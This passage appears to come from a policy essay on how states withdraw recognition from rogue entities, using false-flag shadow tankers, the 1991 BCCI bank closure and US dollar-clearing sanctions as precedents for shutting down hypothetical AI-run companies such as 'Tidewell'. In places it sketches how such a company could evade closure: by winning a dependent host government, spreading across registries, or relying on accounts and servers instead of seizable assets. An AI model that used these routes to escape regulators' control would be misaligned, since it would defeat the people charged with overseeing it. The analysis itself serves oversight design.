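A ship flies a false flag when it claims the nationality of a state that never granted it. The registry it claims to be on may be real, or it may be fake, with a website and certificates that imitate a government's. Windward, a maritime data company, had identified 22 fraudulent registries by mid-2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). Some used the names of countries with no international ship registry, such as Syria and Myanmar. In 2025 somebody was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, an uninhabited island in the Pacific.

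Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that nearly 40 states have told the IMO about unauthorised use of their flags. The IMO's count of such ships has been rising, while two other counts have fallen.

| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Ships of all kinds that its shipping database lists as falsely flagged | 470 (end of 2025) | 587 (November 2026) |
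| Windward | Tankers on international routes broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry | 290 (first quarter of 2026) | 275 (second quarter of 2026) |
| CREA | Russia's shadow fleet under false flags | 101 (October 2025) | 45 (June 2026) |

The IMO figure may be rising partly because states report more cases. Small changes mean little, since one account gives 550 for the end of March 2026 and another gives 529 for April. The fall in the Russian trade is much larger, and CREA attributes it to European navies boarding falsely flagged ships. The Iranian trade shows less sign of a fall. Windward found about 430 active tankers there in 2026 and classed 62% of them as falsely flagged.

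A false flag is effectively a fake charter. It works for the same reason an anonymous company does, which is that the businesses dealing with it often don't check. Port agents, traders and insurers often look at a ship's certificate without contacting the state named on it. If banks treated AI-run companies the same way, a forged entry from an invented registry might be enough to open an account, and no real registry would have anything to revoke.

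### Russia's register as a refuge

Many of the ships that gave up false flags moved to the Russian register. CREA counted 107 ships that joined it between January 2025 and June 2026, of which 87% were already under sanctions. More than half had flown at least one false flag after being sanctioned. Only 12 ships left the register in that period, and two of them came back.

Fear of seizure seems to have driven the timing. On 10 December 2025 the United States seized the Skipper, a tanker that had been falsely claiming to be Guyanese, in the Caribbean. RFE/RL's *US Seizure Of Russian Tanker Puts Shadow Fleet On Notice* cites Windward's count of 21 flagless ships that took the Russian flag over roughly the next four weeks. Monthly additions peaked at 25 that December and had fallen to three by June 2026. The Maritime Executive attributes the decline mainly to a draft Russian decree that would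 limit the age of ships.

On 3 December 2026, President Putin signed a decree making it easier to register foreign-owned ships under the Russian flag. The Insider's *Путин упростил процедуру перерегистрации судов под флаг России* (2026) reports that foreign owners may register large ships up to 25 years old, and that these ships are exempt from some Russian rules, including the need for a licence to carry dangerous cargo. Stolyarov's *Russia Eases Ship Registration Rules to Bolster Tanker Fleet Expansion* reports that a deputy prime minister expects a significant increase in registrations.

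Unlike the hosts in the earlier examples, Russia gains little from registration fees compared with what it gains from using the tankers to sell its oil. Offering to replace its lost fees would therefore achieve nothing, and each registry that expels a tanker gives Russia more reason to accept it. An AI-run entity could acquire a similar host if a government came to depend on its products, for example by using its software to run a power grid. That government would maintain the entity's charter even if the entity paid no fees.

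### The Bella 1

One of the ships that turned to Russia for a flag, the Bella 1, did so while the US Coast Guard was pursuing it. It was a very large tanker, built in 2000, that could hold around two million barrels of oil. The United States sanctioned it in June 2024 over the Iranian oil trade, while it was registered in Panama. Panama removed it from the register that October, and shipping databases then listed it under Guyana, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Captain from Fugitive Shadow Tanker Reports NY Times* (2026) recounts. The Guyanese flag was false. The ship still carried about 1.8 million barrels of Iranian oil to Asia in the autumn of 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Master of Shadow Fleet Tanker Pleads Guilty in D.C*.

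The Coast Guard intercepted it in the Caribbean on 20 December 2025, as it sailed empty towards Venezuela. The captain ignored an order to stop and fled into the Atlantic. Russia's transport ministry later said it had given the ship temporary permission on 24 December to fly the Russian flag. UiT's *Interceptions in the high seas* (2026) records that the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull on 30 December, and that the ship was on the Russian register by 1 January under a new name, the Marinera. Russia asked the United States to end the pursuit and sent naval support. On 7 January American forces boarded and seized the ship about 190 miles south of Iceland, with British help.

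The United States and Britain argued that the ship was stateless. Addleshaw Goddard's *Legal framework* explains that they treated the Russian registration as ineffective because, in their view, the ship had not clearly left its previous register or fully entered the new one. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* adds that Russia approved the registration without inspecting the ship. American officials also cited a seizure warrant from a US court, but such a warrant cannot by itself override another state's jurisdiction over its ships.

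Russia replied that it alone had jurisdiction over the Marinera on the high seas, according to gCaptain's *Russia Accuses U.S. of Gross Violation of Maritime Law*. It said that it had sent the Americans proof of registration and refused consent to a boarding, and that none of the exceptions to its jurisdiction, such as piracy or slave trading, applied.

Whether the new flag is valid depends largely on article 92, which forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. A small Russian company, Burevestmarin, says it bought the tanker on 17 December, three days before the Coast Guard first intercepted it. If the sale was genuine, the exception probably covers the new flag. The United States refuses to recognise the sale and names a Turkish company as the owner. Its complaint about the previous register is weaker, because the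 tanker's Guyanese registration was false and it therefore had no register to leave.

McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the seizure difficult to justify on the public evidence. Under the Saiga judgment and a similar one from 2014, other states cannot reject a registration because the flag state granted it with little care. The United States might have argued that the ship was using two flags for convenience, which would let other states treat it as stateless under article 92, but it did not develop that claim. McLaughlin allows that the two governments may have had unpublished evidence. A precedent from 1987 is also embarrassing for the United States. RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* recalls that a Kuwaiti ship raised the American flag at sea that year to gain American protection from attacks by Iran and Iraq.

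On the published facts, Russia had the better legal argument, but it lost the Marinera. The Insider's *U.S. court orders jail, deportation for captain of Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* reports that Russian warships were still on their way when the Americans boarded, and quotes a shipping expert who was struck by how quiet Moscow stayed afterwards. Russia's recognition did not help the ship against a navy that refused to accept it. Similarly, an AI-run company's charter from a jurisdiction that still recognises it is of little use if foreign banks refuse it.

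The courts have not settled the ship's nationality. The captain pleaded guilty to disobeying the order to stop and received ten months in prison, so the question never went to trial. The government filed its claim to the tanker under seal, and a judge approved a sale in April 2026. A scrap dealer paid $9.1 million and resold the ship to a Bangladeshi recycler for $20.8 million. It reached Bangladesh on 4 November, while Burevestmarin was still asking the court to stop the scrapping, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026). It sailed there under the flag of the Comoros, whose registry operator the EU and Britain had sanctioned.

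American law may limit the method. On 4 December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the government's claim to the Skipper. The government had filed the case there under a rule for property in a foreign country, but the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) predicts that the decision will endanger other tanker cases if it survives an appeal.

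### What made recognition more expensive

Seizing ships is costly, and governments got quicker results by putting pressure on some of the small registries. The EU and Britain sanctioned Intershipping Services, a private company that operates the registries of the Comoros and Gabon. The number of shadow tankers registering in the Comoros peaked in June 2025 and collapsed within months, and the Gambia's number peaked in October and then collapsed too. CREA links both declines to the sanctions, but it names the company as the operator of only the Comoros and Gabon registries, so the Gambia may have been reacting to what happened to the company. A contractor with foreign clients and bank accounts has more to lose than the government that hired it, which is also why American pressure on UBS worked. Yet by June 2026, 41 of the sanctioned ships that the Comoros had flagged at its peak were flying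 the Russian flag.

Insurance was a less effective barrier. Most reputable shipowners buy liability cover from the International Group of P&I Clubs, a group of mutual insurers. Shadow tankers usually lack this cover, and some carry fake certificates instead. Ships on the Russian register can get state-backed cover, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). When insurers refuse a ship and it sails anyway, the countries it passes bear the risk. In March 2026 the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian-flagged gas carrier, exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage crew, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

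The tanker Caroline Bezengi ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude on board. Estimates of the cleanup cost ranged from $200 million to $500 million. According to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), no insurer came forward, and the company that owned the ship had already dissolved. Alexander and Simon recommend dissolving a dangerous AI-run company, but here dissolution left the victims with nobody to pay them. A state that plans to dissolve such a company should first secure money for the people the company has harmed.

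Governments also sanctioned individual ships. The EU had listed 632 by April 2026 and Britain more than 600. Ships on the EU's list are barred from its ports and from buying many services there. These bans have less effect on a tanker carrying oil from Russia to Asia, which may have to sail past Europe but does not need to stop there.

European authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, inspected its papers and confirmed that it was stateless. This legal basis for boarding disappears when a ship has a real flag. France detained the Boracay in September 2025, which put it out of service for two months, but by January it was sailing under the Russian flag as the Phoenix. In The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026),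 CREA's analysts say the Russian flag makes Europe's method obsolete. Russian warships have also begun to escort tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic, according to Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026).

States can board tankers because they are slow and visible and have to pass through known straits. An AI-run company such as Tidewell has no ship to intercept, so a state would have to target its bank account and rented servers.

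### Whether less oil moved

Losing a registration did not stop most of these ships from trading. CREA found that 72 of the 107 that joined the Russian register had delivered €7.5 billion of Russian fuel by the end of June 2026. Windward found that 87% of the active tankers it counted in the Iranian trade were under sanctions. The Atlantic Council reports that a fair number of Iranian ships got past an American naval blockade in 2026, a far stronger measure than removing a ship from a register.

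These figures do not rule out a reduction, because nobody can observe how much oil would have moved without the pressure. Some capacity did disappear. The Bella 1 went for scrap, the Boracay lost two months, and the United States took and sold the Skipper's cargo of about 1.8 million barrels. But these are small losses for a fleet of several hundred ships or more.

The evidence that shipments became more expensive is mostly indirect. Owners had to register repeatedly, risk detention and sail without ordinary insurance, and crews and lenders presumably wanted more money. Whether the added cost is enough to stop a voyage depends on the value of the cargo. Suppose a tanker carries 800,000 barrels worth $60 each, or $48 million in all. If evading the sanctions costs an extra $1 million a voyage, that adds $1.25 a barrel, and a seller who can accept that much less per barrel will keep shipping.

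Some of the added cost may also have been temporary. A stateless tanker risks capture whenever it meets a warship, while one on Russia's register has real papers, access to insurance and sometimes an escort. The Maritime Executive's article on the Phoenix argues that the Russian flag is now easier, more profitable and less risky. Yet most tankers exporting Russian oil have done without it. Fakti.bg's *The Kremlin is moving towards open denial of responsibility!* (2026) puts the Russian-flagged share at 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026, with the rest sailing under other flags, real or false.

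## The closure of the bank BCCI in 1991

Registries expelled the tankers one at a time, and most of the ships kept trading. Bank supervisors had more success with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). On 5 July 1991 authorities in Luxembourg, Britain, the Cayman Islands and the United States took control of its main operations, and the bank never reopened. But some of those involved had known of fraud at the bank for more than a year, and part of its business in the Gulf continued after the closure.

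### A bank that no supervisor saw whole

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972 with capital from the ruler of Abu Dhabi. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran the group from London for most of its existence. By the end it had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries.

The figures below come from *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a case study of the closure by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading economies. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published the study.

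| Part of the group | Charter | Offices in July 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI S.A. | Luxembourg | 47 branches and two subsidiaries, in 15 countries |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches in 28 countries |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various countries | 255 offices in about 30 countries |

Luxembourg was responsible for supervising BCCI, which did most of its business elsewhere. British supervisors could inspect its London offices but not its books in the Cayman Islands. BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors, neither of whom had the right to examine everything. *The BCCI Affair* (1992), a report to the US Senate by John Kerry and Hank Brown, concludes that BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, designed this structure to evade government control.

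Inside the bank, managers largely ignored these divisions. *BCCI's Criminality*, a chapter of the Senate report, quotes the bank's liquidators as finding that the group often failed to identify which of its companies was responsible for a transaction. An AI system could likewise run several companies as one business, while each registry had records only of the company registered there.

Supervisors' preferred remedy is consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a whole banking group, including its foreign offices, but nobody was doing this for BCCI.

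### Early warnings and the college of supervisors

Several American agencies knew some of the facts years before the closure, but the information often didn't reach the people who could use it. In 1981 a group of Middle Eastern investors asked the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for permission to buy a Washington bank later called First American. The Senate report found that the Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence that BCCI was behind the purchase. The Federal Reserve still approved the sale, relying on the buyers' denials, the reputation of their lawyers, and the lack of objections from the CIA and the State Department. Another regulator knew that BCCI might be using front men to buy American banks but did not pass this on.

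By 1985 the CIA had learned that BCCI secretly owned First American. It told the Treasury and the Comptroller of the Currency, but neither supervised First American. In 1988 federal prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged BCCI with laundering drug money, and the bank pleaded guilty in January 1990. Even after the plea, Justice Department officials lobbied state regulators to keep BCCI open.

European supervisors had meanwhile formed a "college", a standing group in which the authorities responsible for different parts of a bank share information. Its first members were Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland, and others joined later, including Hong Kong in 1989. The Treasury told the British parliament that the college first met in May 1988 (Hansard, 1991). It said the supervisors had wanted a better view of the whole BCCI group for some time, and that this became easier when BCCI appointed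 a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, in late 1987.

The college improved the supervisors' information but gave none of them authority over the whole bank. Each supervisor was still responsible for its own part and could not close the rest.

### Why the supervisors waited

In early 1990 Price Waterhouse took its concerns to Roger Barnes, the head of banking supervision at the Bank of England. That April the auditors, the Bank of England, BCCI and the government of Abu Dhabi agreed on a rescue. According to *Abu Dhabi*, another chapter of the Senate report, the emirate's ruling family and government agreed to buy BCCI formally, guarantee its losses, and replace its head. BCCI would also move its operations and records from London to Abu Dhabi.

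Price Waterhouse certified the 1989 accounts as "true and fair", with a single footnote about the bank's huge unresolved losses. The Senate report found that the auditors would not have signed without assurances from the Bank of England that their certificate was appropriate and necessary for BCCI's survival. Anyone who deposited money after reading those accounts did not know what all four parties knew.

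The supervisors had reasons to prefer a rescue. Disclosing the fraud would probably have started a run, and closing the bank looked disastrous for existing depositors. Shortly after the closure, the liquidators estimated that creditors would get back less than ten cents in the dollar without outside help. A rescue with Abu Dhabi's money might have repaid everyone in full.

The Bank of England also underestimated its powers. After the guilty plea in Tampa, it considered whether it could revoke BCCI's licence and received legal advice that it could not safely do so. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, thought this advice was wrong. He wrote, as quoted in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI*, that the Bank had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act".

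The Federal Reserve had a different reason for not seeking a worldwide closure. It needed about $190 million from Abu Dhabi, BCCI's main shareholder, to prop up First American, and a quarrel could have put that money at risk. A recogniser that earns nothing from an entity can still become a holdout if it needs a favour from the entity's owner.

The supervisors' delay protected existing depositors at the expense of new ones. Closing the bank would have caused visible losses that people could blame on the supervisors, while keeping it open exposed people to a risk they did not know about. Regulators could be similarly tempted to delay closing an AI-run company if its customers have paid in advance or depend on its services.

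The Bank of England also faced little legal risk from waiting. MEED's *Big bills still to be paid* explains that British law protected the Bank from claims of negligence, so the liquidators had to accuse it of acting in bad faith. The Bank of England's *Judgment in BCCI liquidators case against the BoE* recounts that the case, which also named 22 present and former staff, came to trial in 2004 and failed.

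Robert Morgenthau, the district attorney in Manhattan, was not part of the rescue but helped to end the delay. He had been investigating BCCI since 1989. By late spring 1991, according to the Senate report, the main obstacle to the rescue was that he might charge the bank with crimes and set off a worldwide run. The Bank of England could no longer count on keeping BCCI open, and an orderly closure was better than a run. The report may overstate Morgenthau's part, because the subcommittee behind it had given him information. But a run was so easy to start that one prosecutor's threat could plausibly have mattered this much.

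### Secrecy and the events of 5 July

On 24 June 1991 Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report alleging widespread fraud and false accounts. The Bank consulted some of BCCI's other supervisors, and they decided to take control of the assets of both main banks together. Downing Street heard of the planned closure on 28 June, according to a speech in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1991). The closure followed a week later.

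A closure in stages would have been unfair to many depositors. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million in each of ten countries and has only $400 million left. If all ten branches close together, everyone can receive 40 cents on the dollar. If one stays open an extra day and pays its depositors in full, only $300 million remains for the other nine, whose depositors get 33 cents. Advance warning would have had a similar effect, because insiders could have withdrawn their money first.

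Supervisors could not fully trust one another. A host supervisor who suspects that a foreign bank is failing may order it to move assets into the local branch to protect depositors there. The BIS study warns that such an order can itself make the bank insolvent. That was a good reason to consult only a few supervisors before the closure, although the study does not say which ones the Bank of England left out.

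The authorities closed BCCI at 1.15 on a Friday afternoon in London, when it was early morning in New York. No closing time would have suited every market. Some banks had already paid BCCI for currency trades and never received the currency they were owed in return. This danger is known as Herstatt risk, after a German bank that failed in 1974.

| Place | Action on 5 July 1991 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
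| Luxembourg | The supervisor asked a court to suspend BCCI S.A.'s payments and put it under controlled management | The court ordered its liquidation on 3 January 1992 |
| Britain | The Bank of England asked a court to wind up BCCI S.A., and the court appointed provisional liquidators | The court issued a winding-up order on 14 January 1992 |
| Cayman Islands | The governor appointed a receiver for BCCI Overseas | The governor revoked its licence on 22 July, and a court ordered its winding-up on 14 January 1992 |
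| New York and California | State officials seized and closed BCCI S.A.'s agencies | Officials paid the agencies' creditors through separate liquidations |

The authorities took control of the bank's money before ending its legal status. In the Cayman Islands, they revoked its licence 17 days after the receiver's appointment. This sequence would leave the owner of an AI-run company less time to move its assets than Delaware's draft would, which does not require anyone to freeze foreign accounts.

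Only a few jurisdictions acted together on the day of the closure. Luxembourg's supervisor then told the supervisors of BCCI S.A.'s other branches what had happened and asked them to take the same action. Two charters supported 110 branches, so the jurisdictions that had issued those charters had much more control over the branches than over subsidiaries with their own charters.

### Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong and the businesses that survived

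Abu Dhabi, where BCCI's senior managers worked by then, was apparently not told about the closure in advance. MEED reported that money was in transit from the emirate that day, and judged that Abu Dhabi had clearly been acting in good faith. Kerry and Brown, however, found that its government had known of BCCI's crimes since at least April 1990 and had apparently withheld what it knew from the auditors until November. Warning Abu Dhabi would have risked revealing the planned closure, but surprising it also had a drawback, because its failure to cooperate afterward hampered the Federal Reserve's investigation.

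Hong Kong closed its BCCI subsidiary a few days after the others acted, when Abu Dhabi declined to support it. The subsidiary turned out to have enough assets to pay everyone. The South China Morning Post's *Liquidation success raises new BCCHK questions* reports that creditors got all their money back within six years, with interest to follow. Some of them argued that the bank should never have gone into liquidation. It may have been solvent, but a run could still have brought it down. Closing a dangerous AI-run company could likewise bring down a sound one that shared its name or software.

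In the United Arab Emirates, a separate BCCI business called BCC Emirates stayed open and eventually became Union National Bank. Gulf News' *UAE long running banking saga gets closure* calls that bank a successor to BCCI. The National's *After 22 years, UAE branches of defunct BCCI finally liquidated* reports that liquidators for BCCI's own eight branches in the country were appointed only in 1996 and finished in 2013.

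A surviving subsidiary keeps its assets for its own customers, and creditors of the failed group can usually claim no more than the value of the group's shares in it. The subsidiary's survival doesn't necessarily mean the closure failed, since local depositors kept a working bank and Abedi's circle no longer ran it. A new name and owner would be much less reassuring at an AI-run company if the same AI agent were still making the decisions.

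### How local claims affected creditors

Some countries reserved the assets of local branches for local creditors, a practice called ring-fencing. American law treats a foreign bank's branch like a separate company and gives that branch's creditors first claim on all the bank's assets in the United States, including dollar accounts that belong to branches elsewhere. Britain and Luxembourg instead treated BCCI S.A. as one bank and let creditors from anywhere claim a share.

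The liquidators of the main companies agreed to combine their assets in one pool and pay all its creditors the same percentage. The Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' *Re BCCI (Overseas) Ltd* (2009) explains that creditors who had already received something from a local liquidation could ask the pool to top up their payment. If the pool was paying 50% and a depositor owed $1,000 had received $300 locally, he could claim another $200. A depositor who had received $800 locally got nothing more but did not have to give any back. Ring-fencing therefore helped creditors mainly where the local branch happened to have good assets, and left less for everyone else.

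In January 1992 BCCI's main companies pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to forfeit all their American assets. The forfeiture could have left foreign creditors much worse off, but the agreement with prosecutors divided the money into two funds. One paid a $10 million fine and mainly protected the American deposit insurance fund, while the other went to innocent creditors worldwide.

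Disagreements between countries still delayed payment. The liquidators needed courts in three countries to approve a settlement with Abu Dhabi, and a Luxembourg judge rejected the first version as too favourable to the emirate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New BCCI Settlement Plan May Be Near*. Creditors received their first payment in December 1996, more than five years after the closure. MEED's *BCCI creditors finally get their first pay out* reports that the liquidators paid $1.35 billion and held back almost as much. Part of the reserve was for creditors in countries that had not yet joined the pool, such as Germany, Japan and Cyprus.

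Creditors recovered far more than expected. By 2009 the pool had paid them 86.5% of their claims. Fitch (2013), in *BCCI Creditors Head to Saudi for One Last Collection*, put the total recovered by the end of the liquidation at about $8.5 billion, or 86% of what was lost. Abu Dhabi had agreed to contribute up to $2.2 billion, roughly a quarter of the total. The Cayman court credited much of the recovery to close cooperation among the main liquidators. But creditors waited up to 22 years, and Kerry and Brown blamed Abu Dhabi for breaking its 1990 promise, which should have repaid depositors in full.

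### The 1992 minimum standards

BCCI had opened in dozens of countries although no authority supervised the whole group. A country could refuse it, as Singapore did in 1973 and 1980, but many host countries assumed that the home supervisor was doing its job. In July 1992 the Basel Committee told host countries to check whether it was, in *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992).

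The document sets four standards. A capable home supervisor should oversee the whole group, and the home and host supervisors must both consent before a bank opens an office abroad. The home supervisor must be able to gather information from the bank's foreign offices. If the host supervisor finds that any of these conditions is not met, it may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The last standard matters most for coordination. A host country could now refuse a bank simply because the bank's home country did not supervise it properly. The host no longer had to prove that the bank was dishonest or persuade other countries to act with it. Banks that wanted to expand then had a reason to choose a home country with a good supervisor, and a country with lax supervision could lose business.

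The standards have a large exception, though, which lets a host admit a badly supervised bank if the host agrees to supervise the local offices itself. The standards are also not legally binding, and the Committee could only urge countries outside its membership to follow them. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law review article, argued that they did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that let banks escape it. That criticism is fair where a host was eager for the business, but it seems too pessimistic about hosts that wanted to refuse a bank, since the standards gave them clear grounds to do so.

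They were also better suited to keeping a bank out than to removing one that was already there, though hosts could put pressure on existing offices. The IMF's *Managing Risks to the International Banking System* (1996) lists measures such as setting deadlines and making a bank restructure its branches.

The Basel Committee now lists the 1992 document as superseded, but its main ideas remain in the Core Principles, the committee's general standards for bank supervision. *Principle 12* (2024) requires supervisors to oversee banking groups on a consolidated basis. According to BIS guidelines, other principles forbid countries to license or host shell banks, which have no real management where they are licensed and do not belong to a properly supervised group.

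A similar rule for AI-run companies would let country B exclude Tidewell unless Tidewell's home country could inspect the AI agent and every company the agent ran. Banks generally need a licence in each country where they take deposits, but an ordinary company can often sell into another country without permission. B would therefore have to require AI-run companies to apply for permission first, or it would check them only after something had gone wrong.

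### Deposits, branches and managers

BCCI depended on depositors' trust, so announcing its closure destroyed much of its value. A country that let a branch stay open would have had a bank with a notorious name, no support from its head office and customers queuing for their money. Being the last host was therefore worth little, unlike in the example where the final holdout collects $100 million a year. Farmers might keep buying Tidewell's forecasts after a scandal as long as they were accurate, so a holdout could still gain from hosting it.

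Because the bank had branches, officials could also lock the doors, take the records and question the staff. A bank cannot easily move its loans and deposits to another country overnight. An AI-run company has much less reason to keep an office in each country where it trades.

Governments could also punish the people in charge. MEED's *BCCI executives sentenced* reports that an Abu Dhabi court gave twelve senior executives prison terms totalling 61 years. They included Abedi, who was in Pakistan, and his deputy Swaleh Naqvi, who was on trial in the United States. Both were out of the court's reach at the time, but neither could run a bank in Abu Dhabi again without risking arrest. Officials cannot arrest an AI agent, though they may be able to arrest its owner.

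## Cutting banks off from the dollar

Supervisors in several countries had to act together to close BCCI. But the United States can badly damage a foreign bank on its own, because most banks that handle international trade need dollars and get them through American banks. It has used this power against banks that served North Korea, Iran and Russia. Private banks often refused more business than the US government required, and some smaller banks took the customers that the large ones dropped.

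### How a foreign bank reaches dollars

Because a bank usually cannot join another country's payment system, it opens an account at a bank in that country, called its correspondent bank, which sends and receives payments for it. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) explains how this works when two companies pay each other in the currency of a third country.

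Suppose a customer in country B owes Tidewell, the invented forecasting company, 5,000 US dollars. The customer's bank keeps its dollars at one New York bank, and Tidewell's bank in country A keeps its dollars at another. The customer's bank deducts $5,000 from the customer's account and asks its New York bank to pay Tidewell's bank. That New York bank sends the money through the American payment system to the other, which adds it to the account of Tidewell's bank. Tidewell's bank then credits Tidewell.

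The dollars never leave the United States. Neither company has any connection with America, but two American banks had to process the payment, and both must obey American law. If one New York bank dropped Tidewell's bank, another might accept it, but the American government can order all of them to refuse, which makes the United States a choke point. Hong Kong has its own system for settling dollar payments, but HSBC, which settles them, also needs access to American banks.

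Correspondents also drop foreign banks without being ordered to. They have to monitor a foreign bank's payments, and the authorities can sometimes hold them liable if that bank breaks money-laundering rules. If a correspondent earns $50,000 a year from a small foreign bank and spends $40,000 checking its payments, a government warning that doubles the cost of checking would make the account unprofitable. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value of cross-border payments grew. A few large banks handle most of the volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues*, so a bank that loses one correspondent may struggle to replace it.

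SWIFT, which people often confuse with this system, is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. It transmits the instruction to pay $5,000 but never holds the money. A group of 239 banks founded it in 1973, partly because European banks did not want to depend on a messaging system that Citibank was promoting. By 2020 it connected more than 11,000 institutions.

A bank cut off from SWIFT can still use its dollar accounts at American correspondent banks by sending instructions by email or encrypted telegram, though the German research institute SAFE calls this very cumbersome. If it loses those correspondents, it has no dollar account to pay from, even if it can still send SWIFT messages. The EU has the most direct legal power over SWIFT, and the United States over dollar accounts, though each has some influence over the other's system. Losing access to dollars is especially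 serious for trade. At the end of 2020, the dollar accounted for 39% of payments sent over SWIFT, barely more than the euro, but 86% of trade finance.

### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, of being a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government. It acted under section 311 of the Patriot Act, which lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and then forbid American banks to hold correspondent accounts for it.

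The declaration took effect on 20 September, according to the notice by FinCEN (2005), the Treasury's financial crime agency. The ban on accounts was still only a proposal, as FDIC (2005), an American bank regulator, told the banks it supervises. The Treasury did not issue the final rule until 14 March 2007, so for eighteen months no rule under section 311 required an American bank to close its account with Banco Delta Asia.

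Others acted before the rule took effect. The day after the Treasury's announcement, Hong Kong's banking regulator sent every bank it supervised a circular, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (HKMA, 2005), which advised them to consider taking "appropriate actions". Banco Delta Asia's customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management, and about $25 million in some 50 accounts linked to North Korea was frozen.

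Banks in other countries also began to turn North Korean customers away. FinCEN encouraged this by warning American banks in an advisory that North Korea might be looking for accounts elsewhere.

The $25 million then held up talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, because North Korea would not shut down its reactor until it had the money back. In March 2007, days after issuing the final rule, the Treasury announced that the money would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, but the bank would not accept it. Macau released the accounts in April, but American officials still could not find a commercial bank willing to make the transfer. In June they arranged for Macau's monetary authority to send the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which passed it to Russia's central bank, which paid it into a North Korean account at a small bank in the Russian Far East.

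The banks had sensible reasons to keep refusing. The final rule was still in force, and officials who wanted the money moved in March might, a year later, investigate whoever had moved it. In the earlier example, a bank earns $1 million a year from an AI-run entity and $200 million from customers who need dollars. If officials withdraw an accusation against the entity but the bank sees even a 1% chance that they will renew it, keeping the entity as a customer carries an expected loss of $2 million, twice what the bank earns from it. North Korea was an unusually unattractive customer, so most reversals should be easier than this one. Still, a registry could restore Tidewell's charter in a day and no bank might be willing to reopen its account.

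Banco Delta Asia itself waited much longer. Its owner, Stanley Au, petitioned FinCEN to rescind the rule, saying he was willing to fix whatever it was worried about. FinCEN kept the rule until August 2020, when it repealed the ban and issued its *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)*. Even then, FinCEN said it would reassess whether the bank was a money-laundering concern, which gave other banks little encouragement to resume business with it.

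### Iran, SWIFT and INSTEX

According to *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), choke points like these are common in international networks, which tend to form around a few hubs. The paper argues that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off, provided its domestic laws let it give the necessary orders. Earlier writers, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected networks to develop several competing hubs, which would weaken any one state's control.

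Farrell and Newman compared the histories of two networks, the internet and SWIFT. They found that the United States could collect information from the American companies that carry much of the internet's traffic, but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from it. They expected the United States and the EU to be able to do both with SWIFT, as long as the two agreed. They describe the comparison as a check on whether their theory is plausible, and two cases can't support much more than that.

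Cipriani and colleagues' main example is Iran, where 19 banks and 25 other institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The EU banned the service in March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. From 2004 onwards, human rights groups had also asked SWIFT to remove Myanmar's military-owned banks. Cipriani and colleagues report that SWIFT refused because no EU law required it to.

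The United States and other powers agreed to lift the SWIFT ban in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. The EU opposed him, but SWIFT again removed the main Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. This fits poorly with Farrell and Newman's view that Washington might struggle to use SWIFT against united European opposition. SWIFT belongs to its member banks, and the largest need dollars, so American pressure on them probably mattered more than the location of SWIFT's headquarters.

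France, Germany and Britain tried to get around the problem in January 2019 by setting up INSTEX, a company that would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money there. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to Iran, and an Italian firm buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. Under INSTEX the Italian firm would pay the German one, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the Iranian pistachio exporter, so no payment would cross Iran's border.

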